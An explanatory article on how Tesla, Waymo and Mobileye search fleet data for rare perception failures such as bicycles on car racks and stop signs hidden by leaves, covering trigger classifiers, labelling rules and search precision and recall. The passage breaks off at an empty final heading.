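# How Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye Search Fleet Data for Rare Perception Failures

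## How car fleets send back their own perception errors

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into objects, signs, lanes and free space, and it can fail on ordinary sights. Tesla's detection software, for example, used to report a bicycle strapped to the back of a car as two separate objects, though the two could only move together.

A perception failure occurs when driving software misses, misplaces or misclassifies an object or sign, or detects one that isn't there. (Misjudging what a correctly detected cyclist will do next is a prediction error.) Three companies have described ways to find and fix rare perception failures: Tesla, the US carmaker; Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company; and Mobileye, an Israeli firm that sells driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers. All three use fleet data, meaning sensor recordings and software outputs from vehicles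 on public roads.

Rare scenes are hard for perception software because of how it learns. Most such software is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label for each image and adjusts the numbers to reduce the average error. Suppose that one training image in 100,000 shows a bicycle on a car. Getting every such image wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to the network's error rate, so correcting these mistakes would barely lower the average error. A set of a million images would contain ten examples, and if most of them show a silver hatchback in sunshine, the network may come to depend on the hatchback to recognize the scene.

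Adding 5,000 more examples would raise the share to about one image in 200, enough for the errors to count. But at the original frequency, engineers would have to search about 500 million random images to find that many. The bicycle is also just one of very many situations in the long tail of driving, which are each rare but together common. If a thousand kinds each turn up once in 100,000 miles, a car meets one of them every 100 miles on average.

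### From discovery to release

A repair starts with first discovery, when someone at the company first learns that a kind of failure exists. A test driver, a passenger or, after a crash, a regulator may report it. Software can also flag symptoms, such as a driver taking back the wheel, uncertain output from a network, or a mismatch between a car's cameras and its map. A person or program still has to work out what caused the symptom, such as a bicycle rack.

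Once engineers can describe a failure, the next step is retrieval, which means finding more examples of it. Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing*, a 2020 post about searching the company's driving logs, shows that an engineer can start from a photograph of a cactus, or even a drawing of one. But the engineer must already have thought of cacti. Even a company that kept data from every mile it drove and had an excellent search engine would not search for a failure that nobody had noticed.

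Even a good query can return mostly false matches when the scene is rare. Some companies send cars a trigger classifier, a small trained model that recognises one kind of scene and triggers its upload. Suppose the classifier catches nine in ten of the scenes it is meant to find and wrongly fires on one in a thousand other images. If the scene occurs once in 100,000 images, a million images yield nine correct matches and about a thousand false ones.

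People or automatic labelling programs then mark the correct answer on the examples worth keeping. Sometimes the team first has to decide what the correct answer is. For example, a bicycle on a car's rack is a bicycle, but the team had to decide to count it as part of the car. Engineers add the labelled examples to the training set and retrain the network.

The repair check shows whether the change removed the failure. In the simplest version, engineers run the old and new networks on examples kept out of training and compare the errors. They also need to include ordinary scenes, because a network that has learned to ignore bicycles on cars might ignore a cyclist riding close behind a car. If the search returned only rear racks in daylight, a test built from its results cannot show how the new network handles a roof rack at night.

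After release, driving on real roads tests the software harder, but the test is slow for rare scenes. If the true failure rate per encounter is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches roughly 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that the software now fails in fewer than one encounter in 100, a company needs about 300 encounters in a row without a failure. If the scene turns up once in 100,000 miles, that takes about 30 million miles of driving.

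Waymo has automated much of this loop. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how it begins with the Critic, a model that scans logs of driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the flagged events as training data and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic verifies the fix. Waymo releases the change only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that discoveries come from rider and community feedback as well as the Critic, and that programs do the labelling automatically.

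This design may miss some perception errors. The Critic evaluates driving, so it may have nothing to flag when the software misses an object without any effect on the trip. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic also all derive from one underlying model, so if that model misinterprets something, the error could go unnoticed on the road and again when the repair is checked. Waymo warns of the general risk that, without a robust Critic, the driving software would be evaluating its own performance. Complaints from outside the company are useful because they do not depend on the shared model.

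Mobileye has a more basic objection to relying on such loops. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to US investors, lists "identifying and fixing edge cases one by one" among the shortfalls of systems that learn from data. The company prefers to build in abstractions, which it says can make large sets of unfamiliar cases familiar without repeated retraining. That might reduce the number of failures, but someone would still have to find the objects that the abstractions handle badly.

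### What each fleet can look back at

Tesla's main fleet belongs to its customers, and the company does not record their drives continuously. Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, two kinds of camera clip can leave a car, each up to 30 seconds long. A collision or airbag deployment produces the first kind, which Tesla links to the vehicle identification number. The second kind is for "fleet learning", requires the owner's consent and is not linked to the car. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says a clip may be several megabytes and the data may not capture an entire event.

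If Tesla's engineers notice a new failure, most of the previous week's video is unavailable to them. They can search the clips saved by earlier triggers, which are the rules or models in the car that determine when to save and upload a recording. Otherwise they have to send out a new trigger and wait for the scene to happen again, as they did with stop signs hidden by trees. With a very large fleet, the wait can be short. They cannot trace an anonymous clip back to its car and fetch the minute before it began.

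Tesla also runs its own test cars. According to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, these carry sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and they send recordings to the company whenever they are in use. For robotaxis, Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* allows the same two kinds of clip as for customers' cars, so running a robotaxi service does not by itself give a company full logs.

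By 2020, Waymo had turned logs of 20 million miles of driving into a searchable catalogue of billions of objects, and in 2026 it measured its data in exabytes. An engineer who learns of a failure today can look for it in drives from years ago and run new software on the old recordings. But the logs only cover places where Waymo's cars have driven, so they cannot contain an oddity found only in a city the cars have never visited. By August 2026, the cars had driven a little over 200 million miles without a human driver, all in the places Waymo serves.

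Mobileye's technology is in far more vehicles, but the company collects far less data about each scene. Mobileye reports that its chips are in more than 230 million vehicles and that it works with over 50 carmakers. An estimated 8 million or more of those vehicles contribute to its shared map, and in 2025 they sent data from 34.5 billion miles of road, about 170 times Waymo's driverless total. Mobileye's *Road Experience Management* puts the data sent at 10 kilobytes per kilometre, after software in the car has filtered out everything the map does not need. At that rate, the 2025 total would be about 555 terabytes, less than a thousandth of an exabyte. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would produce 5 kilobytes of map data in 30 seconds, compared with several megabytes for a Tesla clip.

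Nobody can recover the original picture from such a summary. If the camera software misses a sign, the summary omits it. An engineer can detect the omission only by comparing the summary with other cars' reports of the sign or with the shared map, if it already contains the sign.

### Conditions nobody listed

The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) distinguishes a weakness in the system from the circumstance that exposes it. The weakness, called a functional insufficiency, is either a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign missing from the list of signs to recognise, or a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's range. The circumstance, called a triggering condition, is a specific feature of the situation that sets off the weakness and so contributes to dangerous behaviour.

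ISO's example is a car on a highway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Poor recognition is the functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign on that road look like a vehicle. The standard calls the wrong output of a single component an "output insufficiency", a term that covers most perception failures. An output insufficiency may cause dangerous behaviour alone or only in combination with others. For instance, a second sensor might overrule the mistaken camera and the car would drive on normally, but the same camera error could cause dangerous braking if the second sensor were also wrong.

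*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the method of ISO 21448 as shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets their own acceptance criteria, and must define a process for monitoring the system in use.

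Finding the triggering conditions is the hard part. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis summary from the Technical University of Munich, finds no mature method for doing it systematically. Analysts will think of glare, heavy rain and a branch across a sign, but there are too many combinations to list. Fifty kinds of object that might each ride on any of fifty kinds of carrier make 2,500 pairs, even without counting differences in lighting or viewing angle. Fleet data is useful because real traffic contains such pairs in realistic proportions, including ones that no analyst would have written down. But it only helps if somebody notices the failure or a trigger saves the recording.

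### Checking a company's account

An outsider who wants to judge a story of discovery and repair needs these facts:

- How did the company first notice the failure? A crash report and an automatic flag imply very different powers of discovery.
- What was the search rule, in enough detail for someone else to apply it?
- How many miles, clips or images did the search cover?
- What was the search precision, the share of returned examples that were what the engineers wanted?
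- What was the search recall, the share of all real examples that the search returned?
- How did the old and new software do on the same test, and where did the test examples come from?
- How often did the failure occur on the road after release, per encounter or per mile?

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 4,021 unusual 20-second driving segments from Waymo's logs. They searched the logs using written rules for categories such as debris and special vehicles, together with a multimodal language model. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles (the search precision), or about 0.03% of the original total.

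Search recall depends on how many relevant scenes are in the 6.38 million miles that the search did not return. If reviewers would have kept even 0.03% of those miles, the search found only about half of the relevant scenes. Xu and colleagues say that their scenarios occur with a frequency below 0.03%, but their trial supports a lower limit of about that size, because every scene that the search missed would raise the true frequency. The rules also work on automatic labels, including detected objects, so a rule that looks for a detected object cannot return one that the labelling software missed.

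Few accounts of a repair include numbers like these, and how much a missing number means depends on whether the company had to provide it. A speaker at a talk doesn't have to give figures and can pick the one example that worked. A company post is also voluntary, but it leaves a written text that others can hold the company to. A patent applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to build it, but need not show that any car uses it. Reviewers and rivals expect a research paper to include a method and results, though researchers still choose which experiment to publish.

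Regulatory filings rank highest because the law determines when a company must disclose a problem. Part 573 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), partly so that the agency can judge whether the corrective action is adequate. The current version, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, still requires both defect reports and quarterly reports. A safety recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of such a defect and its remedy, which for driving software is often an update. Mobileye's 10-K is also a legal filing, but its purpose is to inform investors, and it need not list the objects that a camera misses. A perception failure that does not amount to a safety defect falls below Part 573's reporting threshold, so it may be disclosed only in a talk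 or not at all.

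## Tesla, 2019: bicycles carried on the backs of cars

Tesla's best-known example of fixing a perception failure comes from Autonomy Day, an event it held for investors on April 22, 2019. The presentation lasted nearly three hours (Reisinger, *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*, 2019). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the audience to expect robotaxis with no one in them the following year (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*, 2019). Andrej Karpathy, who explained the vision software, led Tesla's computer vision team from 2017 to 2022, including its in-house labelling, according to his website. He knew the work at first hand, but he was also helping to promote it.

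Tesla's object detector drew a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each thing the software needed to track. When Karpathy joined, it drew two boxes for a car with a bicycle on the back, one for each object. He called this "kind of correct", because both objects exist. But the planner, which chooses the Tesla's path, and the controller, which carries it out, needed to treat them as one object. The team requested similar images from the fleet, labelled each pair as one car and retrained the network. Karpathy said the detector improved and that retraining had "sort of fixed" the problem.

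### A cyclist at highway speed

Karpathy did not describe how Tesla's cars behaved when the detector reported the extra bicycle, and the effect would depend on the planner. Suppose a Tesla is 40 metres behind the car carrying the bicycle, and both are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour). If the planner uses the bicycle's measured speed, the Tesla may drop back to leave room for a cyclist to swerve or fall, which would be a nuisance. If the planner instead uses a typical bicycle speed of about 6 metres a second, the gap appears to close at 24 metres a second, with less than two seconds to avoid a collision. The Tesla could then brake hard and cause a crash on a busy highway.

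Rear racks also often hold bicycles sideways. Software that infers an object's direction of travel from its orientation could predict that the bicycle will ride out of the lane. A towed vehicle poses a similar problem because it is also attached to another vehicle, and one later led to a Waymo safety recall.

### One box or two

A detector learns to reproduce the boxes that annotators draw. If annotators are told to box every car and every bicycle, a car with a bicycle on its rack should get two boxes, which is what Tesla's network produced. In ISO 21448's terms, the weakness was at least partly a gap in the specification.

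Other teams divide objects differently. Vats, Rathee and Davis (2025), in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, quote the written rules for one of Waymo's public datasets. Under these rules, a pedestrian's outline includes an umbrella or a handbag but not a bicycle the person is pushing, while a person riding a bicycle is labelled a cyclist. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from an e-scooter and a bicycle, also labels a person pushing a bicycle as two objects. So a cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle is then labelled as two objects instead of one.

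*Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of lidar recordings from several vehicles and a roadside unit, includes its annotation specification. The default is to draw one box around a trailer and any cars on it. For trucks, the researchers chose a different rule, which includes ordinary cargo in the truck's box but excludes vehicles. Neither rule mentions a bicycle strapped to a pickup. An annotator could box the bicycle separately as a vehicle on a truck, or use the trailer category, which covers "other vehicles" attached to a pickup.

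Another option is to label both objects and link them. *D²-City* (2019), a dashcam dataset from the same month as Autonomy Day, has separate boxes for a bicycle and its rider but gives both the same group number, so anyone who needs a single object can merge them. If a car and the bicycle on its rack were labeled this way, the planner could use the shared number to treat them as moving together, and the bicycle would still have its own box if it fell off. However, the network would have to learn the links as well as the boxes, and the planner would have to use them. Tesla's rule discards the bicycle, so the rest of the software can stay the same.

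In a lecture summarised in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), Karpathy described labelling data as a way to "program" a neural network, and the work as highly iterative. But a new labelling rule is harder to apply consistently than a new line of code. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling for driving systems. They found that teams frequently revise the instructions after annotators run into a question the instructions don't answer, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The revisions make the dataset inconsistent and create rework, and one interviewee described sending finished batches back for correction.

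Every exception also makes the instructions longer. An expert interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) complained that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand their guidelines. Annotators still make mistakes when the rules are written down. Vats and colleagues found a Waymo scene in which the labels follow a rule and then break it shortly afterwards.

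Some newer models can take the written rule as an input, so changing the rule doesn't necessarily require retraining. Vats and colleagues used Google's Gemini to locate pedestrians and check the results against Waymo's guidelines over several rounds. On 101 images, hand-picked because their labels followed the guidelines, the average overlap with the correct outline was 81%, compared with 69% for Gemini in a single pass. Each round takes three calls to a large model, which is probably too slow for a moving car, but the method could be useful for checking labels.

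### How the repair works, and how it could backfire

Tesla needed both the new labelling rule and the new images. The rule could change the network only through training on images labelled under it. If annotators had labelled the fleet's images under the old rule, training would have made the network better at drawing the second box.

The labels on images already in the training set also matter. Suppose the set holds ten old pictures of bicycles on cars, each with two boxes, and the team adds 5,000 new ones with a single box. The old pictures then make up 0.2% of the examples and do little harm. If there were 2,000 old pictures, they would make up 29%, and the network might keep giving the second box about that much confidence, enough to pass a cautiously low threshold. Engineers could find most of the old pictures without the fleet by searching the existing labels for a bicycle box that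 overlaps a car box.

To leave out the bicycle, the network has to learn a cue that distinguishes a bicycle on a rack from one in use. The lack of a rider or wheels that hang clear of the ground would be good cues. Overlap with a car would be a bad one, because a cyclist close behind a car overlaps it too. If the training set has few cyclists in that position, the network can get nearly all its examples right by relying on overlap.

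The new errors could outnumber the old ones. Suppose that cars meet cyclists who overlap a car 50 times as often as they meet loaded bicycle racks. If the retrained network misses one in 50 of those cyclists, it makes as many mistakes as a network that gets every rack wrong. Detecting an extra bicycle may cause needless braking, but missing a cyclist could lead to a death.

Another risk is that annotators draw the single box around only the car's bodywork. A bicycle on a rear rack might add half a metre to the car's length, and its wheels can stick out at the sides, so a car that pulls up close behind would have less room than its planner calculates. Karpathy doesn't say whether Tesla's box included the bicycle.

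### What the fleet sent back

To find more examples, the team started with one or a few images of the pattern. Karpathy said a "machine learning mechanism" then let the team request similar-looking examples from the fleet. He did not explain the mechanism at Autonomy Day. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla used a trigger classifier to find hidden stop signs in 2020.

On stage, Karpathy showed six images of cars with bicycles on the back as examples of what the fleet might return. The images are weak evidence of search precision, since a speaker naturally picks good examples. Even if they were a random sample of everything the cars sent, six correct results out of six would show only that precision was above about 61%, with 95% confidence. The images provide no evidence about search recall.

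Karpathy did not say how many images the team collected or labelled, and he gave no error rate before or after the change. He did not mention a test on real cyclists near cars. CleanTechnica's live coverage does not mention the bicycle, so the evidence for this example is about a minute of his talk.

The talk is also vague about how Tesla first found the problem. Karpathy presented the repair as one pass through what he called the data engine, Tesla's loop of finding errors, retrieving similar examples, labelling them and retraining the network. He named uncertainty in the network and a driver taking over as two signals of an error. If lane detection performed badly in tunnels, for example, the team would add an image of the failure to its unit tests to verify the fix later, and would collect more tunnel images from the fleet.

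Neither signal is well suited to finding the bicycle. A network that has learned to draw a box around every bicycle is likely to be confident about one on a rack, and a driver would take over only if the extra box made the car behave badly. An engineer may instead have noticed the two boxes on a screen. Karpathy talked of the team "stumbling" on such a car, which suggests a chance discovery but is too vague to confirm one.

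### Cut-ins, where the answer arrives later

Karpathy gave a much more complete account of a different project. Tesla's software needs to anticipate cut-ins, when a car in the next lane moves in ahead of the Tesla. Tesla had its cars send data whenever this happened. The recording shows when the other car crossed over, so a program can go back to an earlier frame and label it automatically, for example as 1.3 seconds before a cut-in. Karpathy said that Tesla could get about half a million images this way, with no human labelling. From these, the network could learn for itself that a turn signal or a slight change of angle often comes before a cut-in.

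Tesla then ran the network in shadow mode, making predictions in customers' cars without controlling them. The network could raise a false alarm by predicting a cut-in when the other car stayed in its lane, or miss a cut-in that did happen. Karpathy showed a false alarm in which a car drifted towards the line and back. Either error triggered an upload, and the clip joined the training set already correctly labelled. The team repeated the cycle until it was satisfied with the balance of errors, and only then let the network influence the driving. Karpathy said the release came about three months before the event, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, written during the presentation, gives the same timing.

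This works because the car can observe within seconds whether the other car enters its lane as predicted. The labels still depend on perception, since the software has to detect the other car and the lane lines correctly to register a crossing. If it never detects the other car, it can record neither a cut-in nor a miss.

A longer recording could show that the bicycle stayed at a fixed distance from the car's bumper for half a minute at highway speed, which is good evidence that nobody was riding it. A program could use that to find examples, or even to label the two objects as attached. But no recording can show whether an attached bicycle should count as part of the car, because that depends on what the planner needs. Shadow mode has the same limitation. It could find every frame in which the old detector drew two boxes and the new one drew one, but a person would have to check which of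 those bicycles had riders.

Some perception tasks do allow automatic labels. Karpathy described using a car's forward radar, which measures distance well, to label the distance of vehicles in the camera image, so that a network could learn to estimate distance from the image alone. Tesla could not have used radar to decide whether to count a bicycle and the car carrying it as one object or two.

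Karpathy gave no false-alarm or miss rates for cut-ins either, although shadow mode must have produced them. CleanTechnica's writer, a Tesla owner, was disappointed not to see more of the system at work.

### A truck on a truck on a truck

Karpathy also argued that the fleet turns up things nobody would think to simulate. He showed a truck carrying a truck that carried another truck, and said he hadn't known this was possible. He said Tesla used a simulator extensively but had trouble reproducing the look of the real world and the way people react to one another. Musk added that a company that tests its software only in its own simulations is grading its own homework.

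The picture of the trucks supports the claim that real roads contain surprises, but it doesn't show that a search found one. A person was surprised by the image, but Karpathy didn't say why the car had sent it. It might have come from a random sample or from a request for something else. He also didn't say that the network had made a mistake. The things that surprise people differ from the things that networks get wrong. Any driver is used to seeing a bicycle on a car, yet the detector's output for it was unusable. The other searches Karpathy mentioned were for boats, construction sites, animals and debris such as tires and cones, all of which somebody had to name first.

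Simulation has improved since then. According to notes on a later Tesla presentation that Sawyer Merritt posted, the company now has a neural network that generates video for eight cameras at once. Engineers can add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, and replay past failures to test new software versions. This partly addresses Karpathy's complaint about realism, but engineers still have to think of the events they add by hand.

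Karpathy ended by claiming that Tesla's rate of progress was proportional to how often its cars encountered rare situations. This is roughly right for retrieval. Musk expected more than a million cars to have the new driving computer within a year. If a million cars each drove 30 miles a day and encountered a particular kind of scene once every 100,000 miles, they would come across 5,000 examples in about 17 days. A fleet of a thousand cars would need about 46 years.

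How soon a company discovers a new kind of failure depends on what its cars upload and what reviewers notice, as well as on mileage. If a fleet drives *M* miles a day and meets an unknown kind of failure *r* times per mile, the company spots about *M* × *r* × *u* × *s* cases a day, where *u* is the share that the cars upload and *s* is the share of those uploads in which a person or a program notices the problem. A larger fleet increases *M*, but if only a person can notice the problem and the staff can look at only a fixed number of clips a day, doubling the uploads halves *s*, and the company discovers new failures no faster.

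## Tesla, 2020: stop signs hidden by trees

In February 2020, ten months after Autonomy Day, Karpathy told ScaledML, a machine-learning conference, about another repair. His team had taught Tesla's software to recognise stop signs, including ones partly hidden by trees. His talk is the fullest public account of how Tesla notices a perception failure, collects examples and tests the fix.

Karpathy's pictures showed how much US stop signs vary, even though each is a red octagon with one word on it. Road workers hold some in their hands, others hang on gates or swing out from the sides of school buses, and some have a plate that reads "except right turn". For most of these, finding the octagon is easier than working out whether the sign applies. An open gate may still carry its sign, and a driver turning right can ignore the one with the plate. A sign behind leaves is hard to find at all because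 the camera captures only a few patches of red, and a car that misses them may enter a junction without slowing down.

### How the team noticed

Karpathy named four signals of trouble detecting a stop sign: a flickering detection box, high network uncertainty, a first detection that comes too late, and a mismatch between the map and the camera.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a newsletter summary of the talk, mentions flicker as one clue to the hidden signs. A detector scores each candidate object in each frame of video and draws a box only if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a half-hidden sign scores 0.55, 0.46 and 0.53 in three successive frames. Its box appears, vanishes and comes back. Real signs don't vanish and reappear like this, so a short program can flag the sequence without a correct label. But a sign that scores 0.1 in every frame gets no box,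 so there is no flicker to detect.

Flicker alone also doesn't show what caused it. In a 2017 thread on Tesla Motors Club, an owners' forum, one driver reported that the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's display just after the windscreen wiper passed over the camera, on about 80% of sweeps.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) tested checks of this kind. The checks were programs of at most 60 lines that flag implausible output, such as a car that flickers in and out of a video or an object that lidar detects and the camera doesn't. Across four applications, 88% to 100% of what the programs flagged was a real error. The programs could also correct some errors automatically. If a bounding box is missing from one frame, a program can infer its position from the frames on either side and use the result as a training label.

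Searching for uncertain predictions finds many of the same signs as searching for flicker, and a program can measure uncertainty from a single frame. If the network gives a patch of leaves a 50% chance of being a stop sign, the image is worth reviewing. However, networks can also be confidently wrong. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in lidar detections where the model's confidence was as high as 95%, which a search for uncertain predictions would miss. The model had misplaced or misclassified those objects, so there was still a detection to check, but a nearly covered stop sign may score 0.02, about the same as an ordinary bush, and produce no detection.

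Searching for late detections finds stop signs that a branch hides from a distance but not from close up. A car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) needs about 38 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If it first detects the sign at 20 metres, it has to brake almost twice as hard. A program could flag every stop sign that the car first detects within 40 metres, but it would also flag signs around bends and behind parked lorries, and it would miss any sign the car never detects.

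A map can expose even a sign that the camera never detects, because the map shows a stop sign at a junction where the camera finds none. This fails for signs that the map lacks, such as a new one or one held by a road worker, and it gives a false alarm when the map still shows a sign that the council has removed. If the map is built from camera data, as Mobileye's is, a sign that was already overgrown when the first cars passed may be missing from the map too, and could then escape all four signals.

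Karpathy didn't describe how the team worked out from the flagged clips that leaves were a common cause.

### A classifier of a few kilobytes

The team then needed thousands more pictures of stop signs behind leaves. It trained a trigger classifier offline on images it already had and sent the classifier to customers' cars. The cars ran it alongside their normal software and uploaded images with high scores. None of this required a firmware update, so the team could start a new search at any time. Only "maybe 10%" of the uploaded images showed hidden stop signs. The team had those labelled and retrained the main network. Karpathy said Tesla had built up tens of thousands of examples.

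Tesla's patent on the method, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), explains how such a small program can do this. Karpathy is the sole inventor. The patent dates back to a US filing in September 2018, and the European Patent Office granted it in May 2025.

The classifier does not start from raw pixels. As the car's main network processes an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers and passes it to the next. The trigger classifier reads the list from one of the intermediate layers. It can then be as simple as a weighted sum:

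*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list from the main network, **w** is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. If the score *s* is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the car uploads the image. In one of the patent's examples, **x** has 1,024 numbers, so the classifier has 1,025, which take up about 4 kilobytes at four bytes each. Cars could start collecting images of a new kind of scene within minutes.

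Intermediate layers contain more information about the image than the final output does, so they may retain traces of a red edge among leaves even when the network detects no sign. Because the main network has already extracted useful features from the image, the classifier needs few training examples, and the patent suggests 100 to 1,000. A car might store 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

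When Tesla retrains the main network, the numbers in its intermediate layers change, and the old classifiers' weights may no longer fit them. The patent therefore describes retiring those classifiers and training new ones for the new network.

Engineers can also attach conditions to a trigger. A car might upload at most one image every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving, or keep only the highest-scoring image from one location within ten minutes. These rules reduce duplicates, but they make the number of uploads a poor guide to how common a scene is. A car that passes six overgrown stop signs on a short trip may upload one image or none.

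Karpathy's examples in the patent include a bicycle on the back of a car and one in the front rack of a bus. The first filing came seven months before Autonomy Day, so the patent probably describes the "machine learning mechanism" that he left unexplained there.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has been harder to convince. According to Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2026), which tracks the application, the examiner was still rejecting it in the seventh round. He considers the idea an obvious combination of two earlier patents, one on stacked neural networks and one that compares scores with a threshold, and he finds the phrase "final output" unclear. The dispute doesn't show whether the method works, because neither patent office tested how many hidden signs it finds.

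### Requests found in owners' cars

Some owners have inspected their cars' software to see what data Tesla requests. In the 2017 thread with Snuffysasa, one owner reported finding upload requests with names such as "Confusing lanes", "barrier" and "slope up/down". Another request, "label: construction", had triggered that day and saved an image. The car had also given two forward-collision warnings without logging them. The owner found a likely reason in the code, which limited that trigger to one vehicle model.

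This is good evidence that Tesla could request named scenes, with conditions attached, more than two years before the talk. It is weaker evidence that Tesla used trigger classifiers, because the labels could have come from the main network's own output and the owner did not report a request for hidden stop signs.

Other accounts come second-hand from Green, a hacker known for inspecting Tesla's software. Armstrong, in *Tesla Applies Autopilot-Style Feedback to Other Systems With Dynamic Triggers*, cites Green in reporting that Tesla was extending its triggers from driver assistance to other parts of the car. EVNow, a forum member who also cites Green, argues that triggers request data so rarely that Tesla already has plenty of cars for its current searches. If so, reviewing and training take more time than waiting for examples.

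Fleet-learning clips are anonymous, so Tesla says it cannot give owners copies. An owner therefore cannot find out from the company whether a clip from their car showed a hidden stop sign.

### What 10% search precision leaves out

Suppose Tesla wanted 20,000 correct examples. At 10% search precision, its cars would have to upload 200,000 images, and reviewers would reject 180,000 of them. At five seconds per image, the review would take one person about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Finding as many examples by looking through random images would take much longer.

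The rejected images are useful too. Many probably show red leaves, other red signs or shop logos, which a better stop-sign detector must learn to ignore.

Search precision does not determine search recall. The same 200,000 uploaded images, 20,000 of them correct, would mean a search recall of 80% if the cars had passed 25,000 hidden signs while the classifier was running, but 5% if they had passed 400,000.

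Karpathy didn't mention measuring search recall. To estimate it, engineers need a sample of hidden signs found without the classifier. For example, they could pick junctions from a city's records of its stop signs and check how often the classifier fired when a car passed a sign hidden by leaves. If it fired on 150 of 500 such passes, search recall would be about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 34%.

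The classifier probably doesn't miss signs at random. It learns from hidden signs that someone has already found, and it depends on traces that signs leave in the main network, so it is most likely to miss the signs with the most leaves in front of them. The invented figures below show how this could skew the collection.

| Share of the sign covered | Times cars pass such a sign | Share the classifier catches | Examples collected |
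|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 60,000 | 25% | 15,000 |
| Half to 90% | 30,000 | 16% | 4,800 |
| More than 90% | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| All hidden signs | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |

In this example, one in ten hidden signs on the road is more than 90% covered, compared with one in a hundred in the collected images. Collecting ten times as many images with the same classifier would still leave the share in the collection at one in a hundred.

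### Requesting what the car cannot detect

S4WRXTTCS, a Tesla owner on the same forum, asked how anyone can create a trigger for something the car can't detect. The owner suggested looking for moments when the software classifies the road as clear and the driver brakes hard, but pointed out that drivers take over for many reasons. More than half of this owner's takeovers were unrelated to any mistake by the car.

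The trigger classifier has an easier job than the detector. The detector has to locate the sign well enough for the car to act on it, and a false detection could make the car brake unnecessarily. A false alarm from the classifier only wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, so engineers can set it to fire on weak evidence.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) showed in *Did You Miss the Sign?* that a detector's internal layers often contain such evidence. They trained a traffic-sign detector on Belgian road images, then looked for regions where an internal layer responded strongly but the detector drew no box. They trained a second, small network to tell which of these regions contained a missed sign. On new Belgian images, it found 80% of the missed signs it was scored on, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. It did equally well on German images, although neither network had trained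 on any.

Simpler methods did much worse. When Rahman and colleagues used separate image classifiers to recheck the boxes the detector had rejected, only 29% or 49% of the alarms were correct, depending on the classifier. Lowering the detector's threshold was no substitute either. The detector missed 25% of signs in normal Belgian images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Getting the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog would have meant accepting every candidate box the detector produced.

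The 80% search recall counts only missed signs that left a response in the internal layer. If one missed sign in ten left none, the true search recall would be 72%. Precision would also be far lower in a fleet than in the experiment, where nearly every image contained a traffic sign. This difference may explain why the precision Karpathy's team got was only about 10%.

A better way to find signs that leave no trace is to use another moment, when the car may detect them. A branch that hides a sign from 60 metres away may not hide it from 15. If the car saves a clip when it detects the sign, a labeller can follow the sign back through the earlier frames and mark it where the detector missed it. One detection is therefore enough to collect the hard views as well as the easy one. Tesla's 2019 cut-in project used hindsight in the same way.

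According to the patent, once enough cars (anywhere from one to 20) have sent images from one place, Tesla's server can tell every car nearby to send images, even if a car's own classifier stays below the threshold. For example, a car in the left lane might have a clear view of a sign that a tree hides from the right lane, and the server could then collect the view from the right. Karpathy explains that a classifier trained on a few hundred examples may fail from some angles, and that those views are valuable for training. The patent adds that such location data may be anonymised and may require the owner's consent. No owner has reported seeing this override in use.

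The US application now also includes a step aimed at failures of the main network. In the version that Prosecution Insights reproduces, the car runs the trigger classifier only if the intermediate result indicates that the main network cannot make a particular classification. The step therefore misses failures that leave no sign in the intermediate result.

These methods extend the search well beyond what the detector reports, but each still needs a trace of the sign in the network, a clear view of it from somewhere, or an entry for it on a map. A stop sign that has been completely overgrown for years has none of these, and the only remaining clue may be that local drivers stop there.

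### From 40% to 99%

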